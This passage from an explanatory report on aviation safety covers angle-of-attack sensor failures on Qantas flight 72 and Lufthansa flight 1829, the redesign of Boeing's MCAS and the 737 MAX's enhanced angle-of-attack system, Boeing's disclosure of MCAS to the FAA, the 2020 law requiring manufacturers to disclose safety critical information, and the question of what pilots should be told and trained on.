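Maintenance can also make several sensors fail for the same reason. In 2008, two AOA vanes on an Airbus A320 stopped moving in flight before the aircraft crashed near Perpignan, France. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered both sensors during a rinse three days earlier and had then frozen. Ice also blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447. Manufacturers can reduce such risks by using different types of sensor, separating their locations and power supplies, and having mechanics service them on different days. Each of these measures makes the aircraft more expensive to build or maintain.

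### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three AOA vanes, and three air data units send their readings to the flight control computers. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its air data units began sending spikes of false data. Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

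The A330's computers used the median for most measurements, but not for angle of attack. Vane 1 is on the left side of the nose, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too. The computers therefore averaged the readings from vanes 1 and 2 and compared all three readings to detect errors.

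Airbus had already found a related problem during a test flight in December 1991. Vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the software rejected vane 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the software, which from then on handled suspect readings as follows:

1. If a reading differed from the median by more than a set amount for over one second, the computers rejected the air data unit it came from for the rest of the flight.
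2. As soon as vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers stopped using the current readings from both and held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took the current average of vanes 1 and 2 without first comparing it with the median.

These rules worked for a steady false reading, which the computers rejected after one second, and for a single short spike, which ended before they used the readings again. They failed if one spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. On the Qantas flight, when the period ended, vane 1's data showed a false 50.6 degrees and vane 2's showed 2.3 degrees. The computers accepted the average, about 26 degrees, and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down.

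Four of the 10 degrees came from the aircraft's stall protection. The other six came from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers and high angles of attack, a purpose similar to MCAS's. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick did not affect pitch. The aircraft descended 690 feet.

The A330's computers also had several layers of redundancy. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, with software that separate teams had written from the same specification. This protects against a programming error by one team, but not against an error in the specification. After the first dive, the computers detected a discrepancy between channels, and other computers took over. These processed the same false data in the same way, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes after the first dive.

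In its safety assessment, Airbus had included a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, and had rated it "hazardous". The only cause Airbus identified was a simultaneous failure of two air data units, with a calculated probability below 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. The manufacturer of the units had not listed repeated spikes among their possible failures. Airbus knew that isolated spikes occurred, but believed that its software could handle any failure of one unit.

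The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure, so the aircraft met its numerical requirement even though the assessment had missed the cause. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by examining every type of input in each mode of the software, especially in the transitions between modes. This would be difficult for a whole flight control system, but it was more practical for a small change such as the one Airbus made in 1991.

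The pilots had two minutes between the first false data and the first dive. They could have prevented the dive by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit, but they received no message instructing them to do so and had no reason to think that the fault could affect the flight controls. The ATSB did not consider it reasonable to expect this of them. When the same type of fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew had a new procedure from Airbus and switched off the faulty part after 28 seconds.

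Airbus later redesigned the software to remove the flaw. The ATSB lists several simpler checks that could have prevented the accident or reduced its severity, including a limit on how fast each reading may change and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 flying as Lufthansa flight 1829 was climbing after takeoff from Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board. About eight minutes into the flight, two of its three angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes froze at about 4.5 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency. All three sensors had the same part number. They had worked normally at takeoff, so the reading was probably close to correct when the vanes froze, but it became dangerous because it no longer changed.

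The A321's stall protection activates at a lower angle of attack as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the angle calculated from the frozen vanes. The co-pilot noticed something odd about the airspeed display and disengaged the autopilot, which allowed the protection to activate immediately. The nose dropped even though the co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back. The aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. It leveled off at about 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet.

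The computers normally calculated the angle of attack from vanes 1 and 2 and used vane 3 only for comparison, so the false readings from the two frozen vanes reached the flight controls before the computers had rejected any vane. About a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, vane 3 differed enough from the other two for the computers to reject it. The frozen vanes thus outvoted the correct one, but this did not start the descent.

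The crew now had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to stay level, and the manual contained no suitable procedure. A fault message referred to AOA sensor 3, so the crew switched off the air data unit for that sensor. This made no difference, and they switched it on again. Technicians on the ground looked at the readings the aircraft had transmitted and suggested that AOA sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off air data unit 2, which disabled the stall protection, and they no longer had to pull on the stick.

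The pilots stopped the descent in about a minute, but they needed 55 minutes and help from the ground to remove its cause. A certification test that measured only the first correction would have recorded a much shorter response time.

In December 2014, Airbus told airlines that if two or three angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes froze at the same angle, the aircraft might keep pitching down even with the sidestick fully back. It instructed crews to switch off two of the three air data units, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory. The procedure still relied on pilots to recognize the problem. A later U.S. directive replaced the American version of this requirement and ordered airlines to inspect, test and replace certain AOA sensors on the A320 family, which includes the A321.

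### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing changed MCAS in three ways before the MAX returned to service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the changes mandatory in the United States. They correspond to the three MCAS safety issues in the agency's review of the redesigned aircraft.

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one AOA vane on each flight | Compares both vanes and shuts down if they disagree |
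| Could activate again after each pilot trim input | Activates once for each period of high angle of attack |
| Could move the stabilizer too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column | Must leave the pilots enough control with the column alone |

In a passage quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA explains that the new software needs input from both vanes to activate MCAS and compares the two inputs to detect a failed sensor. The software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the vanes differ by more than a threshold, which Boeing has given as 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. The vanes differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air flight 610 and by at least 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight after the left one failed, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS on both flights.

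The comparison would not detect a vane that read 5 degrees too high, or two vanes that froze at the same angle. The other two changes limit the harm in such cases. Aviation Today (2020) reports that the software allows at most one nose-down activation per period of high angle of attack. The measured angle must fall before MCAS can activate again, so a reading that stays too high can trigger it only once. A pilot's trim input no longer starts a new cycle.

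The redesigned software also has to keep the stabilizer within a range where pilots can counter MCAS with the column alone, as Boeing had originally assumed they could. Pilots still have to pull back on the column, but they no longer have to diagnose a runaway stabilizer before repeated MCAS commands make the column too heavy to pull.

When the vanes disagree, the crew also loses the speed trim system that contains MCAS. Comparing two sensors usually means losing the function when they disagree, so the manufacturer must show that pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

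The 2020 changes also included an alert for disagreement between the AOA vanes, one of four required design changes listed in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Boeing had removed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor, but one faulty vane could still set off the stick shaker and distort the airspeed and altitude on one pilot's display.

### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

A law that Congress passed in December 2022 also requires the whole 737 MAX fleet to eventually have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way for pilots to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent improvements. In exchange, the law allowed the FAA to approve the two remaining models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, without a complete modernization of their cockpit alerts. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, Boeing must pay for the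 required upgrades.

Aviation Week describes the system as a third source of AOA data. The account in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) is different. The aircraft keeps its two vanes, and five software monitors check whether each vane behaves as it should in a particular situation. Boeing gives three examples:

- As the aircraft lifts off, the vanes should briefly turn to a high angle.
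- Once it has gained enough speed after takeoff, they should return to nearly zero.
- If a bird hits a vane, the vane may turn to a very high angle and its anti-ice heater may lose current.

If a vane fails one of these checks, the software stops its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. An AOA FAIL alert on both pilots' displays identifies which vane failed, whereas comparing the two vanes can show only that one of them is wrong. The software also addresses the false airspeeds and stall warnings that remained after the MCAS redesign. The second check looks well suited to the Lion Air fault, because a vane that reads 21 degrees too high does not return to nearly zero.

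Vanes that freeze at a normal angle during the climb, as on the Lufthansa flight, could be harder to detect. None of Boeing's three examples clearly covers this case, although one of the other two monitors might. The system also includes a switch for stopping the stick shaker if a false reading gets past the monitors. Boeing says Canada's regulator required this switch because the shaker's constant noise and vibration affect pilots' ability to fly safely.

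Boeing tested the system in laboratories, in simulators and in flight, where its tests included simulated faults. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX and concluded that the monitors would have caught every AOA sensor failure they found. This is good evidence for the kinds of failure that 737s have already had, but weaker evidence for new ones. The A330's software had also dealt with almost every known type of false reading before the Qantas accident. Boeing does not report how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane.

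The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. In its statement, the FAA (2026) mentions updated flight control software and cockpit alerts but does not name the enhanced AOA system. The FAA certified the MAX 10, which introduces the system, on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this approval started the deadlines for the rest of the fleet.

From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any new 737 MAX without the improvements. From October 2029, the law prohibits operating any MAX that lacks them. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) says the agency will evaluate the changes for the other MAX models, monitor whether Boeing gives airlines the instructions in time, and check that airlines modify their US-registered aircraft before the deadline.

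In June 2026, Boeing said the system would become standard on all new MAX aircraft once the MAX 10 was certified, and that it would then offer a retrofit for those in service. Until airlines install it, their aircraft have the redesigned MCAS, but crews may still get a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds if one vane fails.

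## Telling the regulator

The FAA can question an assumption about pilots only if it knows which system the assumption applies to and what that system can do. Boeing told the FAA about MCAS in briefings, documents and test flights over several years. But the information reached different groups at different times, and none had complete information about MCAS when the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017.

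### What a manufacturer submits, and to whom

A manufacturer must show that its design complies with every applicable rule, explain how it has shown this, and certify that the design complies. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed on 24 March 2026, describes the usual order of work:

1. The manufacturer applies for the certificate and supplies the preliminary data it has.
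2. It proposes a certification plan, which describes the design, lists the rules that apply and sets dates for tests and documents. The FAA uses the plan to decide how closely to involve itself in each part of the work.
3. It submits hazard assessments, fault trees, test reports and other evidence as it completes them.
4. The FAA issues the certificate once it agrees that the design complies and finds no unsafe feature.

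Engineers in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service handle this evidence. A separate unit, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, works on pilot training. The FAA assigns a level, from A to E, to the training pilots need to move from an older model to a new one. Pilots can complete level B on a computer, while level E requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was for pilots to need no more than level B training.

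When the FAA delegates certification work to Boeing, Boeing's representatives can approve the engineering evidence without the agency's own engineers examining it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Two of the plans covered MCAS, one for the elevators and stabilizer and one for the autopilot and flight control computers. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the safety assessment under each plan. In December 2016 it accepted a revised stabilizer assessment, received the month before, and delegated final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the other assessment because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA made both delegations a few months before the MAX was certified.

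### What the certification engineers knew

In May 2013, Boeing employees discussed whether to stop using the name MCAS. The company's tracking database contained a warning that every "new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because manuals and training had to change. According to the minutes, the group feared that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency.

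Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee in a September 2020 letter that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had expressly called it "new". The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system and sometimes described it as new. Calling it part of the speed trim system was also technically correct.

The dispute is therefore about emphasis, which affected how FAA engineers spent their limited time. The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the committee, found that Boeing had presented MCAS in early briefings as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. As a result, FAA engineers did not review it in more detail.

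The committee also quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which concluded that Boeing's certification documents would not have made FAA engineers aware of the system's "architecture, signal inputs, and limits of authority". These included the use of a single AOA vane and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

The panel thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as novel because it differed from an earlier version on a military tanker based on the 767. The tanker's MCAS used data from at least two AOA sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column. An FAA engineer who knew only the tanker version could easily have assumed that the MAX had the same safeguards.

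For unusual features, the FAA can write an issue paper, which sets out a certification question and how to resolve it. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have required one if they had known the details, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way. It also thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. The panel made this judgment after two accidents, but the question was basic for a system that moves the stabilizer while the pilot is pulling on the column.

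The FAA's knowledge of the 2016 extension to low speeds was just as uneven. Boeing's managers approved the change on 30 March 2016, and their presentation included a plan to inform the agency by having Boeing and FAA pilots try the new software in a simulator around 13 June and in flight around 11 July. Boeing says that it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range on "numerous occasions", and that FAA staff saw the extended MCAS operate during certification flights.

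Boeing did not update all the documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The panel found that the certification plans and some other documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension. In its own review in December 2018, Boeing found that a hazard assessment table still referred to the preliminary limits on MCAS. An FAA pilot could therefore have flown with the extended MCAS while an FAA engineer was reading about the weaker version.

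After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. Its staff concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system, or its links with other systems, from the safety assessment alone. But they found no violation of the rules.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the possible side effects as MCAS changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive" one. It did not oppose delegation in general, but recommended reviewing whether the process could be less bureaucratic so that it would not stifle necessary communication.

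### How MCAS left the training report

About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the extension, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual and training material. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, made the request in an 11:16 a.m. email to an official in the agency's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated only "WAY outside" the normal flight envelope. The official, who did not know about the extension, agreed to remove the references.

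The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about the extension when he wrote. The two leaders of the MAX program told the committee that someone should have informed him and his team, but they were not certain anyone had. A jury later acquitted him of fraud charges over his dealings with the FAA.

In January 2017, Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences tables as well. These tables list what pilots of the older 737 need to learn about the MAX, and are part of the report in which the FAA sets the training for a model. In its December 2018 review, Boeing confirmed that it had removed MCAS from the operations manual and the differences tables, and concluded that doing so had broken no rules.

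By the January request, the FAA had information that could have led it to refuse. Boeing had planned for FAA pilots to fly the extended MCAS six months earlier, and the Aircraft Certification Service was still handling the safety assessments. The review panel, as quoted by the committee, said that certification pilots may not know enough about airline operations, and that the pilots who evaluate training may not know enough about certification. The panel recommended that the Aircraft Evaluation Group be more involved in certification and work closely with the engineers.

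### The result Boeing did not have to share

The House committee found that Boeing had not been required to tell the FAA or airlines about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond. It called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and considered it a strong argument for a disclosure requirement. The FAA's draft review of MCAS also found no violation of the existing rules, so better enforcement would not have brought the pilot's test result to the agency's attention.

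At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the internal sheets that recorded the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about it. One representative asked colleagues in December 2015 whether a single AOA failure could affect MCAS. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty AOA data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not report them to the FAA either.

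Boeing's 2016 survey may help explain why representatives did not speak up. It found that 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. But the survey does not show that pressure was the reason in any of these cases. The representatives may instead have thought that colleagues had settled the question.

How the FAA would have responded to the result is uncertain. When the committee's chair asked FAA Administrator Steve Dickson whether the agency had known about the result after the Lion Air crash, Dickson did not answer directly. He wrote that the FAA had known during certification that an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots train for. The FAA's guidance supported a four-second response, so its engineers might have dismissed the result as an exception. But they could also have asked Boeing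 to test more pilots, which they had no reason to do without the result.

Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that the Boeing pilot who had responded faster replied that more analysis was needed. A regulator who saw both the result and that reply would have had a specific question to pursue.

### The duty to disclose safety critical information

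Congress required the FAA, in section 105 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, to make manufacturers submit safety critical information about airliners, even if the FAA has delegated certification work to them. This requirement, now in 49 U.S.C. § 44704(e), covers new and amended type certificates, but not the supplemental certificates that the FAA issues for some modifications.

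The information falls into five categories:

- **A:** the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety critical function needed to control the aircraft, or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed
- **B:** the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, and how they show the crew which mode they are in
- **C:** any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic
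- **D:** any adverse handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it
- **E:** a system safety assessment for the systems in categories A and B, and for any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

Manufacturers must also report new information and changes to the design or analysis that would "materially alter" an earlier submission. The FAA must set several points during certification to check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. These two requirements address the problem with MCAS most directly, because Boeing changed the system after the FAA had formed its first impression.

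A manufacturer that knowingly violates the duty faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. The FAA must also revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf.

### Three notices and an unfinished regulation

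The law directs the FAA to impose the duty and lets it decide the form, manner and timing of the submissions. So far the FAA has done this only through temporary guidance. Its *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023), Notice 8110.118, took effect on 20 November 2023. Notice 8110.119 extended the policy and updated its references after the 2024 rule on system safety assessments. Notice 8110.120, signed in March 2026, extended it again until 24 March 2027.

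The notices recommend that manufacturers identify safety critical information in the certification plan and update it at agreed milestones, but the notices are not legally binding. In the 2023 notice, the FAA wrote that it was "initiating rulemaking" to make the requirements binding. In March 2026, more than five years after the Act, it used the same words and referred to docket FAA-2024-0159. The FAA had still not issued a final regulation.

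The FAA argues that manufacturers already provide this information under existing regulations, although they may not label it "safety critical". This is a good reason to start with labels, which can help reviewers find what matters. But the argument is less convincing for information like the ten-second result, because the FAA found no violation of those regulations when Boeing did not share it.

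The notices usefully define a material change as one that could affect a showing of compliance, the FAA's level of involvement or a certification assumption, including assumptions about human factors. "Potentially affecting" an assumption is enough, so the manufacturer does not have to show that the assumption is wrong. The FAA expects manufacturers to report a change once it is more likely than not to become part of the design, and does not ask them to report speculative changes.

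### MCAS under the present duty

If the duty had existed in 2016, Boeing would have had to report MCAS in more than one category.

| Category | Would it have covered MCAS in 2016? |
|---|---|
| A: systems that act without a crew command | Yes under the law, but less clearly under the FAA's notice |
| B: autopilot and autothrottle | Probably not, since MCAS operated with the autopilot off |
| C: hazardous or catastrophic failures | Yes, since Boeing rated unwanted activation "hazardous" outside normal flight |
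| D: handling that needs software to meet the rules | Yes, since Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would meet them |
| E: system safety assessments | Yes, since a failure of MCAS could be hazardous |

Category A is less clear because the FAA interprets it more narrowly than the law's wording. In its notice, the FAA expects manufacturers to include systems whose failure or false activation would be hazardous or catastrophic, but the law sets no such threshold for a system that changes the flight path by itself. Boeing rated MCAS only "major" in normal flight, and that rating depended on pilots responding quickly. A threshold based on the manufacturer's rating can therefore exclude a system because of an assumption that the FAA needs to check.

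MCAS would still have qualified because it was rated "hazardous" outside normal flight and helped the aircraft meet the handling rules. But suppose a future system moves the flight controls to save fuel, and its manufacturer rates every failure "major" because it expects pilots to respond within four seconds. Under the notice, the manufacturer could reasonably leave that system out of category A, and categories C and D would not cover it either.

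The ten-second result probably belonged in category C, because Boeing's finding that a slow response was catastrophic fits the law's phrase "has concluded". Boeing could have replied that a failure's severity should reflect a typical pilot's response. A regulation could settle this by requiring manufacturers to report a severe result even if they attribute it to an unusually slow pilot.

The March 2016 extension would have been a clear case for an update, because the larger stabilizer movement could affect the assumption that pilots could hold the nose up with the column. Boeing would have had to report the change by the time its managers approved it, even though the severity rating stayed the same.

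The report might not have reached the official who received Forkner's email a few hours later. The notice is addressed to both engineering and training staff at the FAA, but they still have to share what they receive. The law provides a more direct safeguard by now requiring the FAA to ensure that flight manuals describe any category A system and the procedures for its failure.

Disclosure would have been less certain to reveal the danger of repeated activation. Boeing's engineers had already dismissed that danger, and a manufacturer that believes its assumption still holds may see nothing material to report, even under the FAA's broad definition. Boeing also could not have disclosed how pilots responded to a false AOA reading and all the alerts that came with it, because it had never tested this. An FAA engineer with a full description of MCAS might have noticed the missing test, but only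 after considering the single sensor, the reset after each trim input and the stick shaker together.

### More information for the same reviewers

Fuller disclosure also gives the FAA more to read. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the review panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" assigned to the MAX, and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. A manufacturer that risks a $1 million penalty for leaving something out, but none for including too much, has a reason to submit everything. The FAA could then overlook a system like MCAS even after receiving every relevant fact about it.

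The FAA has taken some steps to make the information easier to use. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a manufacturer that wants to amend a type certificate must start by listing all the new systems and planned changes it knows of in a single document. This would have helped with the original MCAS, but not with the extension, which Boeing approved nearly four years after it applied to certify the MAX. In 2022 the FAA also expanded its use of technical advisory boards, whose members do not work on the project they review. The boards look at the design as a whole and check whether the right FAA offices were involved.

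Another change in 2022 gave manufacturers' employees who represent the FAA a clear way to speak freely with the agency's certification officials. Their employers must investigate any alleged interference and report the results to the FAA. The change could bring out concerns outside the five categories, such as an engineer's doubt about a colleague's answer.

Other cases show that information alone may not change a decision. During Boeing 787 certification, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container, according to testimony cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who concluded that no container was necessary. After battery incidents on two aircraft in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container. On the MAX, FAA managers accepted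 a rudder cable design that at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had recommended against.

For pilot response times, the FAA could ask for a list of the failures that would become hazardous or catastrophic if pilots responded late. This would be much shorter than a full safety assessment. Each entry would state the assumed response time, the delay at which the severity changes and the evidence for both. The entry for a runaway stabilizer in a wind-up turn would list "hazardous" at about four seconds and "catastrophic" at more than ten, which is almost exactly what Boeing had already written in its internal sheets.

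## Telling airlines and pilots

Pilots learn about an aircraft mostly from its manufacturer, through their airline. Boeing writes an operations manual for each customer, the regulator sets the minimum training, and the airline turns both into courses and bulletins for its crews. When something fails in flight, the pilots can rely only on what they remember from this material and what the cockpit shows them.

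### What pilots can use within seconds

| Source of information | Use before a flight | Use in the first seconds of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Explains what a system does, which sensors it uses and how it fails | Only what the pilot remembers |
| Memorized checklist steps | Teach one response to one failure | Fast, once the pilot has recognized that failure |
| Written checklist | Little | Little, because pilots need time to find and read it |
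| Alert | None | Can name the fault, if the designers foresaw it |
| Simulator training | Lets pilots see and feel the failure and practice the response | Faster recognition, if the real cues match those in the simulator |

On Lion Air flight 610, the first officer was still looking for a written checklist while MCAS was moving the stabilizer. The runaway stabilizer procedure could be done from memory, but it helps only once a pilot recognizes a runaway.

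What pilots have already read affects how they interpret the cues during a four-second response. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress in 2019 that pilots need an accurate mental model of new automation, including its limits. She argued that Boeing should have let pilots experience MCAS and its failures in a simulator.

### The case for leaving MCAS out of the manuals

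Boeing's defenders argued that MCAS was a background function, that pilots already had a procedure for its failure, and that manuals should not contain more than pilots can use.

The argument about a background function was reasonable for the original, weaker design. Boeing described this version to at least one airline. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation in July 2014 that covered MCAS in two slides and told pilots to expect a "small amount of trim wheel movement". That description was out of date once Boeing extended MCAS in March 2016.

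The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 is the best evidence for relying on the existing procedure. Its pilots had never heard of MCAS, but they stopped it with the cut-out switches and landed safely. A month later, Boeing officials told the union of American Airlines' pilots that the procedure was the same whatever the cause of a runaway stabilizer.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than teach them the details of its systems. An airliner has far more software functions than a pilot can memorize, and each extra page in a manual makes the others harder to find.

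Boeing applied similar reasoning to a proposed warning light. A November 2012 design memo included an MCAS light on the flight control panel, which would have come on if MCAS failed to operate. Boeing dropped it because the existing light for the speed trim system would cover that failure. Notes from a 2014 meeting about such a warning include the question "after all, what would the crew do?"

This was a fair question, because the loss of MCAS requires no immediate action. The MCAS failure light would not have come on in the accidents, because MCAS was operating. But every MAX pilot would have learned from its label that the system existed.

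### The case against

Pilots who do not know that a system exists cannot consider it as the cause of a problem. KNKT pointed out that a crew might mistake MCAS for the speed trim system, which also moves the stabilizer by itself but more slowly. The captain of the 28 October flight made this mistake in his safety report.

Flight 610 provides stronger evidence that specific information could have mattered. Its crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating, and then retracted them. One sentence in the manual saying that MCAS worked only with the flaps up could have given the pilots a reason to leave them extended.

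The three flights also allow a rough comparison of crews' response times. The Ethiopian Airlines crew flew after Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about repeated nose-down trim, although neither warning named MCAS. That crew most likely used the cut-out switches after 38 seconds. The crew on 28 October took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and the crew of flight 610 never used them.

The warning may therefore have helped the Ethiopian crew diagnose the problem sooner, but three flights under different conditions are not enough to prove it. The crew still lost control, so the warning did not make up for the aircraft's design.

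At the meeting with the American Airlines union, a Boeing official denied that MCAS depended on a single point of failure, arguing that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". This weakens Boeing's case, because a manufacturer that counts pilots as the backup for a system has to tell them about that system. The union was complaining about a function that could take control of the aircraft from the pilots, and did not ask to know about every line of software.

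Most MAX pilots first learned about MCAS from a message that Boeing sent to all 737 customers on 10 November 2018. In January 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material were still valid. Boeing changed its position after the second crash. In October 2019, John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told Congress that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would add it to the manuals.

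### The cost of simulator training

Boeing also had commercial reasons to keep the training short. If pilots of the older 737 needed a simulator session before flying the MAX, airlines would have to pay for it and take the pilots off the schedule. In January 2020, only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If each pair of pilots needed three hours, that simulator would have to run day and night for almost nine months to train them all.

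In December 2011 Boeing promised to pay Southwest, its first US customer for the MAX, $1 million for each MAX delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. Boeing also promised to reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first ten hours if the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calculates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. This is probably too high, though Boeing still stood to lose a large amount of money. The total includes 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it would be about $280 million. The committee also assumes that a simulator requirement would have prevented pilots from flying both models, although the contract dealt with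 simulator training separately.

The training goal influenced the design and Boeing's claims about it. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, listed an autopilot change caused by MCAS as a risk to the goal. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the question, Boeing announced that pilots of the older model would not need a simulator course. The committee also found that the goal discouraged Boeing from adding safety features such as a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates airspeed independently of the usual probes.

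An exchange from July 2014 connects the training goal to an assumption about pilots. Forkner, the Boeing pilot who later asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, wanted to "sell" a trim technique in a checklist as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". A colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots and those who relied heavily on automation. Forkner replied, "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into", referring to the requirement for level B training.

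In May 2015 an official in the FAA's Seattle training group wrote that computer training would probably be insufficient and named six systems, not including MCAS, that might require more. The FAA later accepted Boeing's solutions and provisionally approved level B training in August 2016. It estimated that pilots could complete the approved course in about two hours. In September, Boeing gave its technical pilots an internal award for helping to develop the training.

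Boeing then discouraged foreign airlines from requiring simulator training. In March 2017 Forkner wrote that "Boeing will not allow" it to become a requirement. In June he learned that Lion Air might want it and used the word "idiots" in a message to a colleague. The committee found that he talked one customer out of simulator training that month. In December he boasted that such conversations saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

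Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, told the committee that the goal was safety. A pilot may fly the older 737 in the morning and the MAX in the afternoon, and is less likely to make a mistake if the two handle alike. That is a good reason to make the aircraft similar, but not to leave out training on the differences that remain. With MCAS, the important difference appeared only during a failure, when pulling back on the column no longer stopped the stabilizer.

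A simulator course might not have prevented the accidents. In 2016 the FAA would probably have designed it around the six systems it was worried about, so pilots might never have practiced an MCAS failure. The simulators also had problems; in February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports for the one at London Gatwick. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service.

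### The AOA DISAGREE alert

Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual but included the AOA DISAGREE alert, which did not work on most of the fleet. The alert was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on the 737 NG since 2006 and was part of the MAX design that the FAA certified. Airlines could also buy an AOA indicator, a dial showing the measured angle, but fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

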